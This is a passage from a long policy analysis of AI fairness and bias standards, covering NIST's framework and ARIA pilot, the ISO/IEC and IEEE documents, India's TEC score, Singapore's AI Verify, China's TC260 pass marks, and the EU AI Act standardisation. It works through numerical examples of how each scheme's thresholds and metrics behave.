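NIST gives several reasons for leaving these choices to users. Experts had not agreed on robust and verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness, or on which methods suit which uses. The acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application, and changes as systems, policies and social norms change. Some industries already had their own rules, which NIST did not want to displace. NIST therefore says people should use judgement to choose both the measures and the "precise threshold values". Leaving these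 choices to users also fit the Act, in which Congress had asked for definitions common to all sectors.

These are good reasons not to set one pass mark for everything, but less convincing reasons not to require any measure at all. New York City requires employers to calculate impact ratios without setting an acceptable ratio, and NIST could similarly have listed a few figures that any organisation using AI to select people should report. Selection rates would have been an obvious candidate because they are the easiest to calculate.

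In NIST's defence, requiring even a short list of figures would have meant choosing one idea of fairness over others, and companies might have been less willing to adopt a voluntary framework that exposed them to lawsuits. NIST also acknowledges a drawback of leaving the question open, which is that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" where people cannot settle how much risk to tolerate.

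### The 2023 order and the Generative AI Profile

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, less than a year after chatbots came into wide public use. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that AI had deepened discrimination in areas "from hiring to housing to healthcare", and lists NIST's framework among the steps the administration would build on. According to NIST, the order directed the agency to write guidelines and reports on generative AI, secure software, synthetic content and international standards, and to ensure that testing environments were available.

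NIST published the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, in July 2024. A profile applies the framework's functions to a particular technology or use. This one covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as confident false statements, help with making weapons, and "harmful bias or homogenization", which includes stereotyped or overly uniform output.

For Measure 2.11, the profile's advice is more specific than the Playbook's. NIST suggests running published bias benchmarks, testing with people from different groups, and writing prompts designed to bring out stereotypes. For models that feed into decisions such as hiring, it suggests applying the usual fairness measures to those decisions. NIST does not specify what benchmark score is good enough, but it advises users to document the benchmarks' limitations. Lum and colleagues later found that short tests of gender bias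 did not predict behaviour in realistic tasks, which suggests that a pass mark on those tests would have been of little use.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The framework remained in place because its legal basis was the 2020 Act, although the new administration later ordered NIST to revise the framework.

### Who uses the framework

Federal agencies had no general duty to use the framework. In March 2024, OMB set its own minimum practices for federal AI that affects people's rights or safety, and encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's framework as well. An amendment proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would have added definitions of the framework and its profiles to the law on federal agencies.

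Some states have given NIST's framework more legal weight. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required companies that use high-risk systems to run risk management programmes, and named the framework as one standard for judging those programmes. A company that found and fixed a violation itself would have a defence if it otherwise complied with the framework or a comparable one. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect. In 2025, Texas passed a law with a similar defence that refers to NIST's Generative AI Profile.

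Under such laws, a court would have to decide what it means to "comply" with the framework, because NIST lets organisations choose among the subcategories and sets no result for them to reach. That flexibility did not matter much while the framework was purely voluntary. The court might look at how thorough the company's records are. A company with complete records and a large gap between groups might then have a better defence than one with a small gap and poor records.

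Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports a survey in which 33% of organisations named the framework as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025. By comparison, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 60% named the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An organisation could name the framework whether it had adopted all of it or borrowed a few definitions, so the survey provides little evidence of how many evaluate fairness under Measure 2.11.

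Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, described companies' adoption of recommended practices of this kind as "sporadic and selective at best". They also warned that ineffective procedures could make harmful practices appear legitimate. They proposed a model for scoring how fully an organisation follows the framework. Such a score could distinguish serious users from nominal ones, but it would measure an organisation's procedures, not how its systems treat people.

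### Whether users' systems improved

The surveys do not show whether adoption does any good. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reports that the share of organisations saying responsible AI policies had improved their business outcomes rose by 7 percentage points from 2024 to 2025. But these organisations were judging their own policies in general, and a business can do better without treating its applicants or customers more fairly.

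In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) looked more closely at where the framework might fail. They asked a language model, GPT-5.5, to play four roles at a consumer lender, from a senior executive to the person in charge of the AI system, rather than studying real companies. Each role had to apply the framework to three problems, including an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. In half the cases the lender used a conventional model to estimate the risk of a loan, and in the other half it used a chatbot-style assistant that helped staff decide. Simons and Broniatowski ran each combination five times and had a language model score the 120 responses.

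The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own jobs, but had more difficulty making those tasks affect the rest of the organisation. Their success depended strongly on their role, because some staff lacked a clear route to anyone with the authority to change the system. Plausible reductions in risk were even rarer than effects elsewhere in the organisation. The framework also fitted the conventional model better than the assistant, whose risks arise partly from how much staff rely on it.

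This is a believable account of how a company could follow Measure 2.11 and leave its lending unchanged, for example if an analyst documents a disparity that no executive acts on. But the study tests how a language model reasons about the framework, and real staff may do better or worse. Simons and Broniatowski also found reductions in risk only where the work had value to the wider organisation, a result influenced by their scoring rules, which defined risk reduction as a further step beyond such value.

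Better evidence would come from comparing impact ratios or error rates at companies before and after they adopted the framework, and at similar companies that did not adopt it. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Because the framework lets each company choose its own measures, a researcher would first have to persuade the companies to calculate the same figures. NIST said in 2023 that it planned to evaluate the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness.

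### The ARIA pilot

In 2024, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that aims to measure risks directly. Laboratory tests can miss problems that appear only when people use a system, so ARIA combines scripted prompts with tests by human users. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven applications.

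The programme's lead told AFCEA, a defence and technology association, that NIST based the pilot's three scenarios on risks in the Generative AI Profile. In the first, an application had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, a harmless substitute for protecting private or dangerous information. In the second, it planned meals around a user's diet, which represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias. The third tested whether it would confidently state falsehoods when giving travel advice.

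Each scenario had three levels of testing. NIST first ran a fixed set of prompts. Then red teamers tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to recommend food the user was allergic to. Finally, field testers used it as an ordinary person might. Trained annotators judged the conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) combined these judgements into scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. They used data from 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. They took the mean or median of the answers at each of the three levels of testing, and used the highest of the three scores as the overall score.

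| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teamers | Field testers | Overall risk score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The table is more useful for showing where an application has trouble than for ranking the applications, because each did a different task and the scores have no margin of error. Application C did worst on the scripted prompts, of which there were only eight for meal planning, and best with the field testers. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, or that the prompts were unlike real requests. The overall score also depends on how the scores from the three levels are combined. Averaging them would give Application C 4.2 instead of 6.3.

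In 111 of 964 judgements made before calibration, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules (NIST, 2025). A standard based on such tests would need clear instructions for annotators and a check on how often they agree.

The pilot scored the applications only on validity and reliability. It did not score fairness, although one scenario served as a proxy for harmful bias and an illustration in NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* includes fairness among the qualities the index could cover. The pilot's nineteen field testers were also far too few to compare error rates between groups.

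NIST says ARIA is not designed for oversight or certification. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST official Mark Przybocki said future versions would let agencies and industries tailor the scores to their own risk tolerances. So they would again have to decide for themselves how much risk was acceptable.

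## International standards on risk and bias, and the Asian schemes that set pass marks, 2021 to 2025

While NIST was writing its framework, ISO, IEC and the IEEE were drafting documents on AI risk and bias. Some of these set firmer requirements than NIST's framework, but all of them leave the organisation using them to decide what result is acceptable. India and Singapore built schemes that produce fairness figures. China went furthest towards setting a fixed result, and since 2024 has expected companies to show that at least 90% of a chatbot's answers to test questions are free of listed faults, including discrimination.

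### Five international documents

| Document | What the user does | Fairness measures | Can an organisation fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021), on bias | Reads about sources of bias and ways to measure and reduce it | Names four | No, it contains no requirements |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), on risk | Follows guidance on identifying, assessing and treating risks | Prescribes none | No, it contains only guidance |
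| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), on management | Runs a documented system of policies, assessments, controls and audits | Prescribes none | Yes, an auditor can refuse a certificate |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), on treating bias | Documents data and risks, sets limits before testing and explains differences between groups | Leaves the choice to the organisation | Yes, by omitting a required step |
| IEEE 7003 (2024), on algorithmic bias | Keeps a "bias profile" of the system throughout its life | Leaves the choice to the organisation | Yes, by omitting a required step |

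The earliest of the five, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others. Every program that sorts things is biased in this sense, and the bias may well be fair, as when a university hires mostly qualified people. Rejecting every applicant would remove the bias but would probably seem unfair to the qualified ones.

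ISO/IEC declined to define fairness because views of it vary across cultures, generations and political opinions. It names four measures of it, which are equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, which usually means equal false positive rates. The hiring tool described earlier satisfies only equality of opportunity. ISO/IEC shows why no measure suits everyone with the example of a university that uses AI to award scholarships. The admissions office wants to spread the awards across regions, and a professor wants one particular student to receive one. No redesign of the system can satisfy both, so ISO/IEC advises stating the priorities openly and then choosing a measure that fits them.

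ISO/IEC's specification *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) turns much of this advice into requirements. An organisation must identify the people the system could affect, record where its data came from, use representative test data, and look for groups at risk even if the data do not identify their members. Suppliers of AI systems must tell buyers about features that could cause bias, or say what they are withholding and why.

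It also requires something close to a pass mark. Before evaluating a system, the organisation must set tolerances for how often the system gives correct results, and justify them in writing. Criteria for the system's outputs must be numerical, such as a maximum false negative rate. If the system is more often correct for one group than for another, the organisation must inform the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference.

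The hiring tool decides correctly for 160 of the 200 applicants in group A (80%) and 180 of the 200 in group B (90%). Under this rule, the employer would have to explain why the tool is more accurate for group B. But the rule does not require a limit on the gap in selection rates, which is what a rejected applicant from group B would probably complain about.

The organisation also chooses how strict its limits are. It must name the stakeholders who took part in the decision, and they must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates, but ISO/IEC does not require them to be satisfied for the system to be accepted. An employer could therefore set a lenient limit, record the staff association's objection, and still follow the specification. ISO/IEC still asks for more than NIST does, because an outsider could at least see the limit, the reasons for it and the objection.

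The IEEE published its standard on algorithmic bias in January 2025 and lets anyone download it for free (IEEE, 2025), whereas ISO and IEC sell theirs. The standard took seven years to write, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, a British research institute. DLA Piper's *Landmark AI framework sets new standard for tackling algorithmic bias* (2025) describes it as a set of processes for defining, measuring and reducing bias.

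The central record is the bias profile. In its summary, IEEE distinguishes "productive bias", which guides a system's decisions, from harmful bias, which affects systemic inequality. The organisation has to decide which biases are productive, and this can be difficult. ISO/IEC describes a program that prefers applicants with many years of continuous service and so disadvantages people returning to work after caring for relatives. An employer might consider that preference productive. The profile would not stop the employer from using it, but an auditor could question the decision recorded there.

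### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies are more likely to advertise ISO/IEC 42001 than the other four documents, because an outside auditor can certify that they meet it. The standard covers a company's management system, meaning its policies and objectives for AI and the processes for achieving them. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, carry out internal audits and correct the failings it finds. It can leave out controls listed in the standard if it explains why they are unnecessary. The outside auditor examines records and interviews staff, and normally returns each year to check that the management system still works.

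A certificate is therefore evidence that someone independent has looked at how the company makes decisions about AI. This has some value for fairness, because a certified employer should have assessed how its hiring tool could affect applicants, put someone in charge of the problem and kept records that an investigator could request. Simons and Broniatowski's simulated lender had no such arrangements to connect the analyst who finds a disparity with the executive who can act on it.

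But the auditor does not test the tool. The employer could hold a certificate even if its tool had an impact ratio of 0.5, as long as the employer had followed its own procedures and could defend accepting that ratio. Two certified companies could use different fairness measures and limits, or set no numerical limit. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for compliance with the AI Act, whose requirements apply to particular systems.

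A certificate may also cover less than a customer assumes. ISO/IEC's definition of "organization", taken from 42001, includes only the part of a larger body within the scope of the management system. A bank could certify the department that builds its chatbot and leave out the one that scores loan applications. A customer should read the scope statement and ask separately for test results on the system it plans to buy.

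### India's fairness score

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government body that writes standards for telecoms equipment, turned broad policy goals into a standard for scoring the fairness of AI systems. The government's think tank, NITI Aayog, had published principles of responsible AI that included equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination. In 2022, TEC asked for suggestions on how to assess fairness and described the planned assessment as voluntary, according to Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*. It issued the standard, TEC 57050:2023, in July 2023. The standard's main objective was to set out procedures that produce a score for each fairness measure and one combined score, OpenGov Asia (2024) reports.

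Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe an assessment with three steps. First, the assessor fills in a detailed questionnaire that sorts the system into high, medium or low risk of bias. The assessor then chooses fairness measures and a threshold for each, taking into account the system's use and risk level. Finally, the assessor tests the system in several scenarios and compares how it treats groups defined by traits such as race, sex and age.

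TEC requires thresholds but does not set national ones. A hospital and a recruiter can therefore have different limits, as Bisconti and Galisai recommend for AI errors in general. The drawback is that limits can also differ between two recruiters.

The standard then combines the measures. For each trait, such as sex, the assessor calculates a bias index from $n$ fairness measures. $M_j$ is the system's result on measure $j$ and $M'_j$ is the ideal result, which is zero for a difference between groups. The fairness score combines the indices for $m$ traits:

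$$BI = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(M_j - M'_j)^2} \qquad FS = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}BI_i^2}$$

A score near 1 indicates little bias. The hiring tool's selection rates for the two groups differ by 0.25, but it finds the same share of good applicants in both. A third common measure, the average odds difference, is the mean of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in the share of good applicants found. For this tool, those gaps are 0.133 and 0, so the mean is 0.067. The fairness score depends heavily on which of these three measures the assessor includes.

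| What the assessor includes | Bias index | Fairness score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only the difference in the share of good applicants found | 0 | 1.00 |
| All three measures | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Only the difference in selection rates | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All three measures, plus a second trait with no differences | 0.15 and 0 | 0.89 |

The same tool can therefore score anything from 0.75 to 1. The last row shows that an assessor can raise the score by adding a trait on which the tool treats people equally. A combined score is easy to publish and compare, but readers need the separate results to know what it means. The formula also gives the same weight to a gap in selection rates as to an equal gap in error rates, a moral judgement that is easy to miss in the arithmetic.

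The standard covers only tabular data, such as spreadsheets of loan applicants, and supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. It would suit the hiring tool but not a chatbot or a system that analyses photographs. Agarwal and colleagues, who include two TEC officials, propose extending it to images, text and language models. Their suggestions for text include swapping "he" and "she" in the test data to see whether the model performs equally well on both versions, and measuring how closely a model associates words for jobs with words for men or women. Kristian Lum's results on gender bias benchmarks are a reason to be cautious about such tests.

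There is little evidence that the standard is being used. Two and a half years after it was published, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) reported in *Nishpaksh* that practical tools for applying it were "largely absent". They built a web-based program that takes the user through the three steps and produces a report for certification. Agarwal, a government official, also helped devise the two indices, so their work was not an independent trial of the standard.

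The trial shows how a small change in the formula can reverse a result. Prakash and colleagues trained three models on the COMPAS data. One was trained to equalise selection rates, and they called it the fair baseline. Another was trained on race-related data without any fairness constraint. In the formula for the bias index, they replaced the ideal result with the baseline's result, so the baseline's bias index is zero by definition, however large its gaps are.

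In the published figures, the baseline's gaps are in fact larger than those of the supposedly race-biased model. Selection rates differ by 0.187 between groups under the baseline and by 0.106 under the race-biased model, although the text describes the baseline as the closest to ideal. Calculating the index both ways from the five published measures gives opposite rankings:

| Compared with | Bias index of the "fair" baseline | Bias index of the "race-biased" model |
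|---|---:|---:|
| The baseline | 0 | 0.20 |
| An ideal of zero difference | 0.38 | 0.18 |

An auditor who used the first method would certify the worse model. The fault is in one implementation, and the comparison with ideal values that Agarwal and colleagues describe avoids it. But a trial in several laboratories would expose discrepancies like this, which is a good reason to hold one before anyone relies on the certificates.

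### Singapore's AI Verify

The Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, in 2022 and made it open source in 2023. AI Verify is voluntary and covers 11 principles, including fairness, safety and accountability. For each principle, a company answers questions about its processes and cites supporting documents. The software can also test the model for fairness, robustness and explainability.

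Pairing policy documents with test results is useful because the results show how a model treats people, and the documents can explain why the company chose those tests. The fairness checks cover whether the company has a strategy for selecting measures that suit the intended use. The company can then use a decision tree to choose measures based on, for example, whether it cares more about who receives a benefit or about who suffers from mistakes.

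The company makes the final choice, and AI Verify sets no pass mark. As with NIST's Playbook, a recruiter could therefore report only the measure on which the hiring tool looks fair. The process checks would show readers how the recruiter had reasoned, but readers would learn about the gap in selection rates only if the recruiter had also chosen to test it.

The first version of the toolkit handled models that classify or predict, but not generative AI. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation, which maintains the toolkit, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. General benchmarks were of limited help. Participants first had to work out which failures mattered in their own application, then usually create test data, because suitable data rarely existed. Many used a language model to judge the answers and found that people had to check its judgements.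 These findings concern how to test and do not establish whether the applications were fair. They suggest that a single national question bank would have suited few of the applications.

### China's route from a law to a percentage

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Under Article 4, companies must uphold "socialist core values" and take effective steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The Measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment.

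China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, filled that gap. It published a draft in October 2023 and released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) the following February. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. A fuller version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), became national standard GB/T 45654 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended, but a company that needs to file with the regulator has a strong reason to follow it.

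Both documents list the same 31 risks in training data and answers:

- eight breaches of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion, harming the country's image, or promoting terrorism or pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination, made up of the eight in the Interim Measures and a category for any others
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy
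- two failings in sensitive services such as medical advice, namely seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones

TC260 also told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it left these dangers off the list and gave no test for them.

For the listed risks, the company builds banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly. It then draws random samples.

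| What the company tests | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | All the data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
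| Training data, checked by software | All the data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The first bank must include at least 50 questions on each political risk and each kind of discrimination, and at least 20 on each other risk. People mark one sample of the answers, and software marks other samples by looking for keywords or using a model trained to classify text. Under a separate rule, a company may not train on a source, such as a website, if more than 5% of the source's content is illegal or "unhealthy".

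The two refusal tests counterbalance each other. A model that refused every question would do well on the first two rows of the table but fail the third. The questions it should answer include ones on sex, age, occupation and health, so a company can't prevent discriminatory answers by making its model refuse to discuss those subjects. They also include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", which the model has to answer while staying within the political limits.

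The 2025 version is looser in one respect. The 2024 version set all these percentages as requirements in its main text. In 2025, the Standardization Administration of China kept the 90% mark and the 5% limit on sources in the main text, but moved the refusal rates and the two marks for filtered training data to an appendix of reference methods.

### What a 90% pass mark permits

In a sample of 1,000 answers, up to 100 can contain a listed fault. The test questions target risky subjects and most users ask about other things, so this does not mean that 10% of a chatbot's everyday answers are faulty. The greater problem is that the pass mark applies to the total, and neither document sets a separate one for each risk.

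A model could fail every question on three kinds of discrimination and still meet the standard. Suppose a company builds the smallest permitted bank, with 2,000 questions, and includes 50 each on sex, ethnic and age discrimination. Its model gives discriminatory answers to all 150 of these and faultless answers to the rest. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 75 of the 150, so the model would score about 92.5% and pass. The sample would almost never contain more than 100 of them, so the model would almost always pass.

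Such a model is unlikely, but a less extreme one is plausible. A developer could work hard on political content, where mistakes could bring the most trouble, and neglect discrimination. If the bank held the minimum of 450 discrimination questions, the sample would contain about 225, and a model that made no other mistakes could give discriminatory answers to 44% of them and still pass. The laboratory that tested live face recognition for the British police avoided this problem by applying its limit to the group with the worst rate.

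Chance matters less, although it can help a company whose model is close to the pass mark. A model that gave faulty answers to 11% of the questions in a 2,000-question bank should fail, but it would pass on about 9% of random samples. If the company drew five samples and reported the best, it would pass about 37% of the time.

The choice of questions probably matters more. The documents set the size and coverage of the question bank but not its difficulty. A company can ask its model for an essay on why women make bad engineers, which most models would refuse to write, or for a story about an engineer and a nurse, where stereotypes are harder to avoid. When a company assesses itself, as TC260 allowed, it writes both the questions and the rules for judging the answers, so two companies that each report 94% may have used very different tests.

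### What the Chinese test cannot detect

Even a difficult question bank would miss much of what discrimination law covers, because the marker judges each answer on its own. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot to sort job applications into "interview" and "reject". If the chatbot selected people exactly as the hiring tool does, with an impact ratio of 0.5, every answer could pass because no single one would contain discriminatory content. The same applies to reference letters that praise men's ability and women's kindness. Detecting the problem requires comparing many answers about different groups, which the 90% test does not do.

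The Chinese test thus checks whether a system's text contains something offensive, rather than whether the system treats groups differently. This avoids the conflicts between fairness measures, since a count of bad answers does not depend on base rates or error rates. It also needs no data about users' sex or ethnicity. Insults and stereotypes do harm, so the count is useful, but it covers only part of what Article 4 forbids.

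### Use, enforcement and the price of a better test

A fixed pass mark has practical advantages over the international documents. A small company knows how many questions to write, how many answers to check and what result it needs. A regulator can reject a score of 85% without debating what fairness means. The numbers are also public, so critics can calculate what a scheme permits, which they cannot do when each company sets its own tolerance.

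The documents still leave room for negotiation. Under the 2024 rules, a company that missed some requirements could report that it had "partially" met them and explain its plans for meeting the rest. TC260 did not specify what the regulator should do with such a report. It did make individuals answerable for self-assessments by requiring signatures from the company's legal representative and the managers in charge of the safety and legal parts of the assessment.

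The Cyberspace Administration announced that 302 generative AI services had completed their filings by the end of 2024. The public lists name the services but don't give their test scores, so outsiders can't tell how many passed comfortably, how they did on discrimination, or whether their answers improved. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in their introduction to the text from the Standardization Administration of China, doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. Many of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped to write the standard, which may have made the requirements more workable but also gave the companies a say in how hard their own test would be.

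Some of the test's faults would be easy to fix. The regulator could check companies' results with a secret bank of questions and publish the scores for each risk. Adding pairs of questions that differ only in the sex or ethnicity of the person described would reveal some unequal treatment.

Setting a separate 90% pass mark for each of the 31 risks would take more work. If the sample of 1,000 questions were spread evenly, each risk would have about 32, and a model could fail at most three of them. A model that gave faulty answers to 5% of the questions on every risk would pass the test for any given risk about 93% of the time, but would pass all 31 only about 9% of the time. With 200 questions on each risk, it would pass all 31 about 97% of the time, but people would have to mark 6,200 answers instead of 1,000.

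## The European Union's request for standards and what it has produced, 2023 to 2026

The EU chose a slower and more formal route than China, which had a test with percentages seven months after it issued its rules on generative AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, sets goals for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. By October 2026 the EU had given legal effect to one of these standards, which covers how a company organises its work, while the standard on bias was still a draft.

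### How the AI Act divides the work

The Act calls these systems high-risk. They include software for screening job applicants, scoring loan applications and marking students' work, so the hiring tool described earlier would be one of them. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

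Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system, to reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable, and to test the AI system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law forbids, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness (resistance to errors and faults) and cybersecurity.

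Article 9 requires thresholds but does not set them, Article 10 requires a search for bias but does not specify how to measure it, and Article 15 does not define "appropriate".

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show compliance another way. Providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own compliance, so they would use a standard mainly to decide what to check. Standards matter more for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, because their providers can avoid an outside assessment only by applying harmonised standards or their official substitute.

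Article 41 provides that substitute. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or neglect fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is expected, the Commission may write "common specifications" with the same legal effect. It could use them to set a fairness measure and a pass mark. The Commission told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had no plans at that stage to write them. It added that it might issue guidance to cover the delay, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment.

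### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission sent its first request, C(2023)3215, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. In June 2025 it replaced this request with C(2025)3871, which reflects the final text of the Act and sets a later deadline. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, each tied to part of the Act.

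| Area | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping | 12 |
| Transparency | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

Bias falls under datasets rather than having its own area, because Article 10 deals with it there. The 2025 request does not use the word "bias", but it requires the drafters to cover every element of Article 10.

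Bias does not fit neatly under data, because a system can treat groups unequally even when its data are sound. A vendor could train the hiring tool on faultless records and then choose a cutoff that rejects more good applicants from one group than from the other. In principle, the risk management standard should cover this problem, because discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights. The request also allows several standards in one area, and the standards bodies have used that option to start a separate standard on bias.

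The Commission's language on testing is stricter. The standards must include, "where applicable", test methods, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical ways to assess compliance. An assessor can verify both "the vendor has recorded the impact ratio" and "the impact ratio is at least 0.8", but only the second limits what the tool may do. The Commission accepts both kinds of criterion. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as "performance-based", but the detailed terms allow specifications based on a process or a method, so the requirements need not include a pass mark.

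The request also ties the standards to the "state of the art", meaning good practice that the field has already accepted, so drafters need not include experimental research methods. That is sensible for most technical matters, but it could leave a gap for language models. Short bias benchmarks are established, but Kristian Lum and colleagues found that an employer can learn little from them about realistic use.

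### From working group to Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Only one of its standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the steps required for citation.

| Stage | Who acts | What happened to EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Experts in a working group | They finished a draft for comment in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies, which collect comments and vote | It won too little support by the end of January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments |
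| Revision | The working group | It planned a five-day meeting in March 2026 on the disputed comments |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Voting closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | They adopted it on 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | The Commission | It cited the standard on 14 October 2026 |

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which aims to help more people take part in the committee's work, reports that the draft fell short at the enquiry on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records the close of the formal vote, and Digital Policy Alert gives the dates of adoption and citation.

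The Commission follows the drafts long before it decides on them. Seven of its officials have registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law but do not write the text. The committee also sends drafts to the Commission before the public enquiry so that officials can object early. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

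Every harmonised standard must include an Annex Z (Annex ZA in the AI standards) that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to satisfy, and this annex determines how far the presumption of conformity extends. If the standard covers a requirement only in part, the annex must identify what is missing. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering the requirement that the other standard addresses. A buyer can therefore use the annex to check what "complies with a harmonised standard" means for a particular product.

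### How the Commission judges a draft

The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, a standard should:

- be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices
- contain reproducible tests that can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way
- set requirements for the design and properties of the product, not for the competence or resources of the company
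- avoid interpreting the law

These criteria are hard to satisfy together when a standard covers bias. If the standard lets the vendor choose any fairness measure, whether the hiring tool passes depends on that choice, which looks much like the arbitrariness the Commission wants to exclude. If the standard sets one measure and a limit, it comes close to interpreting discrimination law, which European judges apply case by case.

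Drafters could avoid part of the difficulty by standardising how vendors choose fairness measures. For example, a standard could require every vendor of hiring software to report selection rates for each group, and to compare false negative rates where the vendor has reliable records of who can do the job. Two vendors with similar tools would then produce comparable figures. Drafters would still have to avoid implying that a good figure makes a tool lawful.

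*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that standards may be unable to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It calls instead for explicit criteria for choosing them, and for evidence that the choices suit the system and its risks. The provider may then set its own thresholds but has to justify them. The brief also says that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, which rules out much of what ISO and IEC had written about bias.

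In February 2025, two months before the original deadline, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman which drafts had which problems, so the review is not evidence about the bias draft in particular.

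### Why ISO/IEC 42001 would not do

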